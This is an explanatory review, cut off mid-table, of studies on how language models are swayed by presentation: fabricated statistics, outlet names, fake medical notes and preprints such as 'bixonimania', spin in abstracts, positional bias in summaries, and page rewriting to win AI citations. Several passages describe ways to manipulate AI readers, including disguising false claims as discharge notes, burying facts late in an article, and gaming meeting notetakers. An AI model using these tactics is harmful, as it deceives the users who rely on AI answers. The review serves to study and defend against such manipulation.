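Part of this effect may have a simpler explanation. If the analyst says 75 per cent, the partner 85 and the bank 82, the model's estimate will probably begin with a 7 or an 8 whether or not it trusts the analyst, so the wording can't change the estimate much. Under either explanation, presentation matters most for a claim that nobody else supports, so someone spreading a false claim has the most to gain from presenting it well.

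In Liao and Cao's experiment on one model, the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much effect on the model's credibility judgements as the quality of the article's evidence. The name had almost no effect when the model was asked only whether an article cited specific sources, so the model could assess the evidence even though it gave the name more weight when judging credibility. Liao and Cao then shifted the model's activations for trusted outlets in a direction associated with low credibility, which cut the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 41 per cent.

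### Why asking for verification also hurt valid evidence

If a model can find a flaw when asked, an obvious remedy is to put the request in its instructions. Pradhan and Goley tested three additions to the models' instructions. Asking models to evaluate all sources critically had no useful effect. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered some models' trust in impossible statistics, but usually lowered their trust in valid ones by a similar amount. Opus was an exception, as its index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

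The third addition was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as a confidence interval inconsistent with the sample size. Models were instructed to give less weight to any source with such a flaw. This test is unrealistically easy, because the writer of such a checklist must know in advance which flaws to expect. The table shows the index for a lone analyst.

| Model | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist |
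|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The checklist made Opus, Sonnet and, slightly, GPT-5.4 trust valid evidence less. This is probably because models asked to look for statistical problems find them in valid claims too, as they did in the review, where they criticised every valid claim. The checklist made Qwen and OLMo trust both kinds of statistics more.

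The checklist helped the models tell good evidence from bad. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six, from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4 and from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus. Pradhan and Goley therefore overstate the result when they describe it as blanket scepticism without any ability to discriminate, though some of the models did become much more sceptical of good evidence too.

Other instructions have worked better on simpler tasks. Liao and Cao told their model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet. This reduced the outlet's advantage by 89 per cent and made the model more sensitive to the article's content. Similar instructions failed in the earlier experiments by Khan and Dai and their colleagues, in which models chose between articles or cited them. Liao and Cao instead asked directly whether a source was credible, which may make the instruction easier to follow.

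### Invented figures about unpredictable prices

No one else seems to have directly replicated the experiment yet. Pradhan and Goley's first version, in June 2026, covered five models, and they later added GPT-5.4. The closest independent parallel is Aggarwal's *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), which asked 12 models whether an asset's price would rise. Short-term price movements are close to a coin toss, so the right response was to decline to answer.

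The models made a prediction in 24.5 per cent of cases when they saw a short panel of market indicators and in 37.6 per cent when they saw a longer one. They made a prediction in 36.8 per cent of cases when every number on the longer panel came from a different date. In a related test with seven models, the prediction rate rose from zero with no indicators to 50 per cent with seven indicators.

Aggarwal's experiment shows that a professional-looking display can make some models more likely to make a prediction, whether or not its numbers are true. It doesn't show that models overlook visible errors, because the false numbers were consistent with each other and the models had no way to detect them. Three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5) accounted for most of the effect. They made predictions in 1.4 per cent of cases with the short panel and in 40.3 per cent with either the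 real or the fully false one. Four other models never made a prediction and three nearly always did.

In a separate test on stock prices, Aggarwal told the models to decide whether a question could be answered before they acted. This reduced predictions from 54.0 to 10.2 per cent without measurably worsening the panel's performance on questions it could answer. An instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced predictions only to 47.6 per cent. Aggarwal's models had to make one judgement about the question, that nobody can know next month's price, whereas Pradhan and Goley's models had to check the numbers from each source.

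Training may help as well. Pradhan and Goley suggest training on examples where some premises are false and the model has to verify them. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. Some of the cases included impressive but useless indicators. The trained model no longer made predictions on the original stock questions, but it still answered questions that the data could settle. When the response format left no room for reasoning, however, its accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply, and some models trained on slightly fewer cases began making predictions again.

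Ordinary code can find a flaw as simple as the impossible interval. A system could extract the percentage, the sample size and the interval, do the calculation, and give the model the result along with the claim. Pradhan and Goley didn't test this approach. It would work only when a message states its sample size, and an author who knows the formula can invent an interval that passes.

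## False medical claims in hospital notes and preprints

Hospital notes and scientific papers start with some credibility because readers assume that a trained person wrote them. Two experiments tested how much this credibility helps false medical claims. In the first, which was controlled, researchers gave language models hospital notes that contained bad advice. In the second, a researcher publicly posted papers about a disease that doesn't exist, and several chatbots described it as real.

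### Discharge notes, Reddit posts and clinical scenarios

*Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation Across Clinical Notes and Social Media* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reproduces an editorial with the same totals from the *Lancet Digital Health*, which published the study. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts.

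The researchers used three kinds of text. The first was real hospital discharge notes. Physicians added one false recommendation to each, such as advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The second was 140 social media posts, mostly described as coming from Reddit, that repeated common health myths. The third was 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and validated.

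A neutral prompt asked the model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. Ten other versions added a rhetorical device, such as an appeal to authority. A model "accepted" a claim if it did not mark the claim as false.

Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with the neutral prompt, models accepted the false claim in 46.1 per cent of discharge notes and 8.9 per cent of Reddit posts. Acceptance was also low for the clinical scenarios. The discharge-note result is worrying because the models had been told to look for errors. Under similar conditions, Pradhan and Goley's models usually found an impossible confidence interval. A model asked only to summarise a note has less reason to check it for errors.

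### How much of the gap comes from the format?

Physicians invented the false claims in the discharge notes, while the Reddit posts contained myths already in circulation, including one about putting garlic in the rectum. Science-Based Medicine overlooks this difference when it describes the Reddit posts as the same false claims in casual language. Training data probably includes debunkings of many of the Reddit myths, but it is less likely to include a debunking of advice that a physician made up for the experiment.

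Physicians also wrote the clinical scenarios, yet models rarely accepted the false claims in them, so professional language alone can't explain the result for discharge notes. A long note also surrounds one bad recommendation with true details about the patient, which may make it harder to notice. The gap of 37 percentage points therefore probably overstates the effect of format. Putting the cold milk advice in a Reddit post and the garlic advice in a discharge note would test this.

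Across all three kinds of text, models accepted about 32 per cent of the false claims with the neutral prompt. This average depends heavily on the mix. If the scenarios had the same acceptance rate as the Reddit posts, and w is the share of prompts that used discharge notes, then:

46.1w + 8.9(1 − w) = 32

This gives w ≈ 0.62. With fewer discharge notes, the same models would have looked more careful.

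The rhetorical devices allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers presented the same claims with and without them.

| What the prompt added | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
| Many people support the claim | About 12% |

The senior clinician's endorsement had little effect. Even the three-point increase is uncertain, because the wording of the question also changed. In Science-Based Medicine's examples, the question in the neutral prompt is whether a recommendation contains incorrect information, while the question in the clinician version is whether the statement is correct. A discharge note also implies that a doctor wrote it, so a second doctor's endorsement may add little. On the Reddit posts, the endorsement made no material difference.

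The appeal to popularity made models much more sceptical. Ravikiran and Vohra also found that models followed a supposed majority far less often than a supposed expert. Models may have learned that people often defend weak claims by saying how many others believe them. Someone who wants a model to accept a false medical claim would therefore do better to imitate a discharge note than to say that many people believe the claim. Anyone can paste text in that format into a chatbot, though few outsiders can write in a hospital's records.

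### Why a model can score well by rejecting everything

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6 per cent of the false claims, while the small Gemma-3-4B-it accepted more than 60 per cent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) accepted more than 45 per cent on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25 per cent. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. These rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

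One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost everything. It would be useless to a doctor. Because every text in the study contained a false claim, a model that rejected every recommendation, good or bad, would still get a perfect score.

Researchers also asked the models whether each prompt contained a logical fallacy. According to Science-Based Medicine, all the models recognised more than 80 per cent of the prompts that did, but they also reported fallacies in as many as 62 per cent of the neutral prompts, so some of their apparent skill came from a tendency to answer "yes".

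A better test would use two versions of each note, identical except that one gives sound advice and the other false advice. A model would do well only if it accepted the sound advice and questioned the false advice.

### When should a model trust a discharge note?

It is normally right to trust a discharge note, because its writer has usually examined the patient or read the test results and is professionally responsible for the advice. Real notes contain mistakes, but on average far fewer than one per note.

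Suppose 100 of every 100,000 recommendations in real notes are false, and a model catches 54 per cent of these, roughly the rate in the experiment, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It would raise 54 correct warnings and 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its warnings would be correct, and doctors would soon stop reading them. The rates of false recommendations and false alarms are invented, but the example shows why making a model suspicious of every note is a poor remedy.

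This defence doesn't hold when a model has been asked to check a particular recommendation. Discharge notes are usually reliable, so it is reasonable to expect their advice to be sound, but a note that recommends cold milk as a treatment for bleeding is still wrong.

It is more useful to judge each statement in the note separately. Only the hospital can establish that a patient had an endoscopy on Tuesday or left with a certain prescription, so a model should generally accept such details unless other records contradict them. The model can check general medical claims, such as whether milk helps with bleeding, against treatment guidelines. It should check most carefully where a mistake could do serious harm, as with doses and drug interactions.

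If the check finds no support, the model should keep the recommendation in its summary, attribute it to the note and ask a clinician to confirm it. Silently deleting it would be risky, because the doctor may have had a reason specific to this patient. It would also hide a possible error from the people who could correct the record.

Omar and colleagues similarly call for checks against outside evidence before a system presents medical claims as fact. They also suggest training models on small sets of falsehoods labelled as false. Medical knowledge alone may not be enough, since *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. It proposes that future training aim to make models reject flawed requests while still helping with sound ones.

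### How a researcher invented bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets into language models. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she invented a university and a researcher because models give weight to such sources. The team consulted physicians and patients to limit any harm.

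In early 2024, the team wrote two blog posts about bixonimania, a supposed condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. It then put two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before other experts review it.

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April. It describes a program that detects the disease from photographs with 92 per cent accuracy and estimates that one person in 90,000 has it. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It presents a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light increased pigmentation by 15 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent in the control group.

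Both papers contain obvious jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The results section of the first paper includes the words "this entire paper is made up", and the second has "fifty made-up individuals" as participants. The authors thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and the money comes from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

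A specialist could find problems in the papers without noticing any of the jokes. The papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The trial divides participants into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types. The exposed group had much pinker eyelids than the control group before the trial began, which randomisation should have made unlikely.

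The rest looks like ordinary medical research, with ethics approval, a limitations section and the kind of statistical language that made Pradhan and Goley's analyst influential.

### What the chatbots repeated

Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a *Nature* investigation, reports that some of these answers came from questions that named the disease and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that Perplexity repeated the figure of one in 90,000.

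A user who asks what bixonimania is has already suggested that it exists. When Osmanovic Thunström instead described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

A chatbot may also make up a definition for an unfamiliar word. Asking about a second invented disease that no page mentions would show how often this happens. Guessing can't be the whole explanation here, because the blue light and the figure of one in 90,000 match what the team had published.

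### Why the case can't isolate the effect of a scholarly format

Omar and colleagues gave each model a text, so they knew what it had read. Osmanovic Thunström tested live products, whose answers can come from a web search, from training or from both. A web search is the more likely explanation for answers that appeared within weeks, because developers usually need months to train and release a model, although Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training data collected from the web.

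The dates also raise doubts about the role of the preprints. ThePrint places the first answers in mid-April, but the first preprint didn't appear until 26 April. If ThePrint's date is correct, the earliest answers must have come from the blog posts, and a scholarly format wasn't necessary. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* quotes Omar's explanation that models make more errors when a text looks as if a doctor wrote it. This effect may have helped the false claims spread later, but the public experiment didn't compare an academic version with a casual one.

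Perplexity's answer gave the figure of one in 90,000, which the first preprint mentions only in its abstract. The abstract contains none of the jokes. If the search passed on only the abstract, Perplexity's model never received the admission that the paper was made up, and the system needed to retrieve the full paper. A model that accepted the paper's claims even with the full text would have a more serious problem with judgement.

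It also helped that bixonimania was a data void, a topic with so few pages that a handful of planted ones can dominate the search results. Two fake papers about diabetes would have been outnumbered by thousands of real ones.

But many real rare diseases have only a few papers, and a chatbot that dismissed every such disease would fail the patients who have one. A better chatbot would tell the user how little evidence there is. For bixonimania, an honest answer would have been that the only studies were two preprints with the same lead author, and that no independent group had confirmed the disease.

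### From a fake preprint to a medical journal

Human authors also believed the disease was real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. They called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. Their patients with severe pigmentation averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and those with mild pigmentation 3.1 hours, so a disease caused by screens suited their argument. The patient data didn't depend on the citation, but anyone who had read the preprint's methods section would have seen that its participants were made up.

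The article appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which gave the disease a more respectable source than a preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. Testing that would require comparing their answers before and after publication.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The newsletter aicentral attributes the retraction to an inquiry from *Nature*, which published its report on 7 April. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development added the case to its monitor of AI incidents on 9 April, under the title *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). On 10 April, almost two years after the second preprint appeared, the server withdrew *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep for its "fabricated and non-authentic content".

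The exposure led to a viral thread in May that falsely claimed ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral points out, that number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

Chatbots had begun to describe the disease as doubtful before *Nature* published its report, but not consistently. In March 2026, ChatGPT said bixonimania was probably made up and then changed its answer, according to the technology news site Futurism. Several systems gave corrected answers after the report came out, but by then a search for the disease also returned news stories about the hoax, so chatbots could answer correctly without judging the preprints themselves. Testing whether newer systems can judge such preprints would require another invented disease.

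## Slanted abstracts and the summaries made from them

An abstract can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. Authors choose which results to mention and how to word them, and a summary can carry over both choices. Medical researchers call it spin when reporting makes a treatment look better than the evidence supports. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that spin in abstracts swayed all 22 models they tested more than it had swayed human experts.

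### One invented trial, two abstracts

Suppose 400 people with migraine take either Neluvane, an imaginary drug, or a placebo. Before the trial, the researchers choose a primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the drug. Here it is the fall in migraine days per month, which turns out to be 3.1 days with Neluvane and 2.8 with the placebo. The difference of 0.3 days has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.4 to 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also compare eight other outcomes, and one of them, sleep quality, differs significantly. They could write either of these abstracts:

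| With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|
| Patients who took Neluvane had 3.1 fewer migraine days a month. Their sleep improved significantly more than with placebo (p = 0.03). Neluvane is a promising option for patients with migraine who sleep badly. | Neluvane did not reduce migraine days significantly more than placebo (3.1 against 2.8 days, p = 0.40). Of eight other outcomes, only sleep quality differed significantly (p = 0.03). The trial did not show that Neluvane prevents migraine better than placebo. |

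The figures in the left-hand abstract are correct, but it leaves out that the placebo group improved almost as much and how many outcomes the researchers compared. If the drug did nothing and the eight outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. A model might summarise the left-hand abstract as "people who took Neluvane had fewer migraines and slept better". Both claims match the abstract, but most readers would conclude from them that the drug prevents migraine.

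*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that manual checks found spin in 47 to 71 per cent of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials on myeloma, a blood cancer. Of those 25, 20 used optimistic language about unfavourable results and 12 emphasised secondary outcomes, as the Neluvane abstract does.

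### Thirty cancer trials in two versions

Yun and colleagues took 30 pairs of abstracts from Boutron and colleagues' 2014 experiment on human experts. Each pair described a cancer trial with no significant result on any primary outcome. The original abstract overstated the treatment's benefit, and Boutron's team had rewritten it without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length. Both versions used names such as "treatment A", so readers couldn't rely on what they already knew about a drug.

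The models rated each trial from 0 to 10 on five questions, including whether the treatment would benefit patients. On that question, they rated the version with spin 3.38 points higher on average, compared with 0.71 points for human experts. The experts also rated the trials as less rigorous and less important when the abstract contained spin, so they seem to have noticed something was wrong.

One pair of abstracts concerned an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The version with spin gave detection rates of 14.4 and 11.4 per cent for women with mildly abnormal test results, a significant difference on a one-sided test. The version without spin gave the rates for the whole trial, 21.8 and 19.9 per cent, which did not differ significantly. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the version with spin and 3 for the version without.

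The two versions therefore differ in the results they mention as well as in tone, and a careful reader might reasonably rate them a little differently. The rewritten abstracts aren't perfectly neutral either. In another pair, the original abstract described a breast cancer treatment as "at least as effective" as its rival, and the rewritten version described it as "not more effective". The confidence interval ran from a 26 per cent lower rate of progression to a 14 per cent higher rate, so the trial established neither claim. Some of the models' gap may arise because the rewritten version led them to undervalue the treatment. But the experts read the same pairs, so this can't easily explain why the models' gap was almost five times as large as theirs.

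Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The average gap was 1.99 points, but they had no human ratings for comparison. Nobody seems to have repeated either test on 2026 models.

### How spin reaches a plain-language summary

All 22 models also rewrote the cancer abstracts for a reader about ten years old. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. They still rated the treatments more favourably when the original abstract had contained spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B.

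These gaps depended more on which model rated the summaries than on which model wrote them. They were close to the gaps for the original abstracts, so simplification had not removed the spin. The experiment doesn't show whether simplification made the spin stronger. No human readers rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

A system blocked by a journal's paywall may have only the abstract to work from. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their articles. The model rated the claim as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section for six of eight journals, all except those in the humanities and social sciences. Even without deliberate spin, a summary made from an abstract may therefore sound more certain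 than one made from the full article.

### Recognising spin and allowing for it

Yun and colleagues asked models whether abstracts contained spin. The models were right 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 per cent. But even models that scored above 80 per cent inflated their ratings more than the experts had. In tests with impossible statistics, Pradhan and Goley found the same gap between detecting a flaw and allowing for it.

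Another study, *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, got good results from detection alone. In a test set of 60 abstracts, its model identified all those with spin and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others. It then flagged 44.6 per cent of 663 psychiatric abstracts. If its error rates stayed the same, the true share with spin, p, would be about 39 per cent, from p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.446.

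Yun and colleagues tried three ways of getting models to use this ability. The table shows the average gap in the benefit rating.

| What the model received | Cancer abstracts | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Its own earlier verdict on whether there was spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| A request to check for spin and then give the rating | 1.14 | Some reduction |

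Having the model check and rate in one step worked best for the cancer abstracts and needs no outside help. In the colposcopy example, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's ratings from 7 and 3 to 4 and 2. Both ratings fell, so part of the improvement may come from general scepticism. The test can't show whether the request also makes models undervalue treatments that work, because every trial in the cancer set had failed on its primary outcomes. The discharge-note experiment has the same weakness.

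No request can help if the abstract leaves out the primary outcome. A system then has to compare the outcome the researchers originally chose with the one they reported. Ajdovec and colleagues tested part of this task by having three small models vote on whether two outcomes matched. For example, "blood pressure" and "systolic BP" don't match, because the second is narrower. The models judged 90 per cent of 2,496 pairs correctly, although always answering "different" would have scored 79 per cent. They found 79 per cent of the matching pairs, and 76 per cent of the pairs they called matches did match. Older programs trained specifically for this task did better.

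### Why the opening sentence matters

A sentence's position in a text affects whether a summariser includes it. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, measured how often summaries of several news articles included an opening sentence, then moved that sentence to the end of its article.

| Model | Sentence at the start | Same sentence at the end |
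|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 91% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 95% | 16% |

Journalists usually put the most important facts first, so relying on the opening is sensible when summarising news. But it also lets an author disclose an awkward fact in full later in the text and still keep it out of most summaries. Thota and Nilizadeh imagine someone who plants a false story and arranges the text so that a fact-checker's automatic summary omits the false claim. In longer documents, the middle may be a better place to hide such material, since *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that models summarised the beginning and end faithfully but neglected the middle.

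The effect looks weaker in a newer model. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but position explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in similarity. Position had no reliable effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

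*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) singles out one easy remedy. A system divides the text into three parts, summarises each in a third of the length allowed for the whole summary, and joins the results. An author can then no longer keep a fact out of the summary simply by placing it late in the text, though the system may still leave the fact out in favour of others in the same part.

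People can use the same tendencies in meetings, where an AI notetaker often writes the official record. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that some participants will speak early, repeat their points and choose phrases that match the summary's headings, though they did not test this in an experiment. These tactics differ from hiding commands to the summariser in a document, because the participants only say things that belong in a meeting. They suggest that notetakers should give less weight to repetition and stock phrases and should record who said what.

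### When the qualifiers disappear

Summarisers also drop small words that limit a claim. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) changed terms in radiology reports, such as "substantial" to "small", and checked whether the patient's summary changed to match. Another model, GPT-5, judged the summaries. For GPT-5-mini, the best of the six models tested, it found no sign of 22.3 per cent of the changes in certainty and 21.2 per cent of the changes in descriptive terms. GPT-5 agreed with radiologists about as well as two radiologists agreed with each other, so it may have missed some changes that the summaries did reflect.

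Dropping a qualifier from a scientific claim usually makes it broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

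Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one under three different prompts.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made every model here except Claude overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they suspect that the overall tendency to overgeneralise comes from training in which people reward confident, widely applicable answers. Setting the models to write with the least randomness cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent.

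Human experts' summaries of 100 medical articles, written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles. If 30 per cent of the human summaries had such a conclusion, for example, those odds would mean that about 68 per cent of the models' summaries did.

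The standard is strict, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" is enough to count, and few readers would notice. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that a broader claim is sometimes justified. But losing qualifiers is especially harmful when an abstract contains spin, because they may be all that keeps it accurate. If a summary shortens the last sentence about Neluvane to "a promising option for migraine", it makes a claim that even the spun abstract did not make.

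### Measuring whether a summary hides a disagreement

A summary of several documents can also mislead by taking one side of a dispute without mentioning the other. Many tests of accuracy miss this, because they accept a claim if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead split a summary into separate claims and have a model compare each claim with every document. The model labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

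CS-C = (claims with both supporting and contradicting documents) / n

CS-R = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ / (sᵢ + cᵢ)

Here n is the number of claims, and sᵢ and cᵢ are the numbers of documents that support and contradict claim i. CS-C measures how many claims are in dispute, and CS-R how much of the evidence is against them. Suppose a model summarises four documents about Neluvane in three claims:

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Share against |
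|---|---|---|---|
| Neluvane reduces migraine days | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Neluvane has few side effects | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Patients take Neluvane once a day | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three claims are in dispute, so CS-C is 0.67, and CS-R is (0.50 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.25. Suppose the model replaces the first claim with "two studies found fewer migraine days and two did not". A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so all four documents support the new claim. CS-C falls to 0.33 and CS-R to 0.08.

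Liu and colleagues applied the scores to three-paragraph reports that models wrote from the conflicting web pages in Wan and colleagues' dataset. The table shows the average CS-C over 100 reports.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

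About half the claims were in dispute whatever instructions the models were given. This suggests that fairly recent models still state contested claims without qualification, but the score may hide some improvement. If a model writes "two studies found fewer migraine days" and "two did not" as separate claims, each can count as disputed, although the reader learns about both sides. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed rules, which asked models to attribute claims to their sources, helped so little.

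A model can also lower its score by leaving the dispute out. Without the claim about migraine days, the Neluvane summary's CS-C would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, but the reader would know less. The score is therefore more useful for finding claims that need rechecking than for ranking whole summaries.

Liu and colleagues used ConflictScore to help models revise their answers. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from search results, received a list of the conflicts behind their answers, and then answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points, more than when the models were simply told to weigh the evidence. One model, however, abandoned its correct answer that chewing gum is legal in Singapore because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. ConflictScore counts documents without judging their reliability, so an author who publishes the same claim on many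 pages can still distort the result.

### Should a summary keep the author's emphasis?

One could object that a summariser should represent the text, including its emphasis. A summary of a newspaper editorial would be bad if it left out the writer's opinion. Peters and Chin-Yee judge summaries by their fidelity to the original, and a summary that reproduces an abstract's spin meets that standard.

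Summarisers that depart from an author's emphasis can also make the summary worse. Alessa and colleagues found that older, mostly small models changed the overall sentiment in 21.86 per cent of their summaries of news interviews and product reviews, most often from positive to neutral in the case of the reviews. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give an example of a model adding its own slant. A human summary of a BBC article reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described a "growing scandal". Even experts can't always agree on what to correct, since *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that balanced reporting is sometimes hard to tell apart from an attempt to mislead.

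Yun and colleagues asked the models only to simplify the abstracts, which is a good reason not to treat the plain-language summaries as simple failures. That reason doesn't excuse the inflated ratings, because for those the models had to judge whether a treatment would help patients, and an author's enthusiasm is poor evidence of that.

Someone who asks for a summary of a trial usually wants to know whether the treatment worked. The researchers chose the primary outcome to decide this, so reporting it first judges the trial by their own standard. The summary can still include their view: "Neluvane did not reduce migraine days significantly more than placebo, but the researchers consider it promising for patients who sleep badly." If the abstract doesn't give the primary outcome, the summary should mention that it is missing.

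## Rewriting web pages so that AI answers quote them

A company that wants AI answers to quote its website can rewrite its pages, much as companies have long done to rank higher in Google. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named this practice generative engine optimisation and reported that it could raise a page's visibility by up to 40 per cent. Later tests of the same edits mostly found much smaller gains, and in some, a page's position in the search results mattered far more than its wording.

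### How the 2023 study measured visibility

The researchers collected 10,000 questions from nine sources, including real searches on Bing and Google, and stored the text of Google's top five results for each. GPT-3.5 then answered test questions, with citations, using the five stored pages for each. For each question, the researchers picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it, and compared the answers before and after the rewrite.

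Their main measure is the share of an answer's words that cite a page, with less weight for later sentences:

V(c) = Σ w(s) · e^(−p(s)/N) / Σ w(s)

The sum in the numerator covers the sentences that cite page c, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole answer. Here w(s) is the number of words in a sentence, p(s) is its position and N is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two pages, each page gets half of the sentence's words. The researchers then rescale the scores so that they add up to 100 per cent across all the pages.

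Suppose an answer about the Velmora's battery has four sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Page cited | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Owners' forum | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 30 | Manufacturer | 0.61 | 18.2 |
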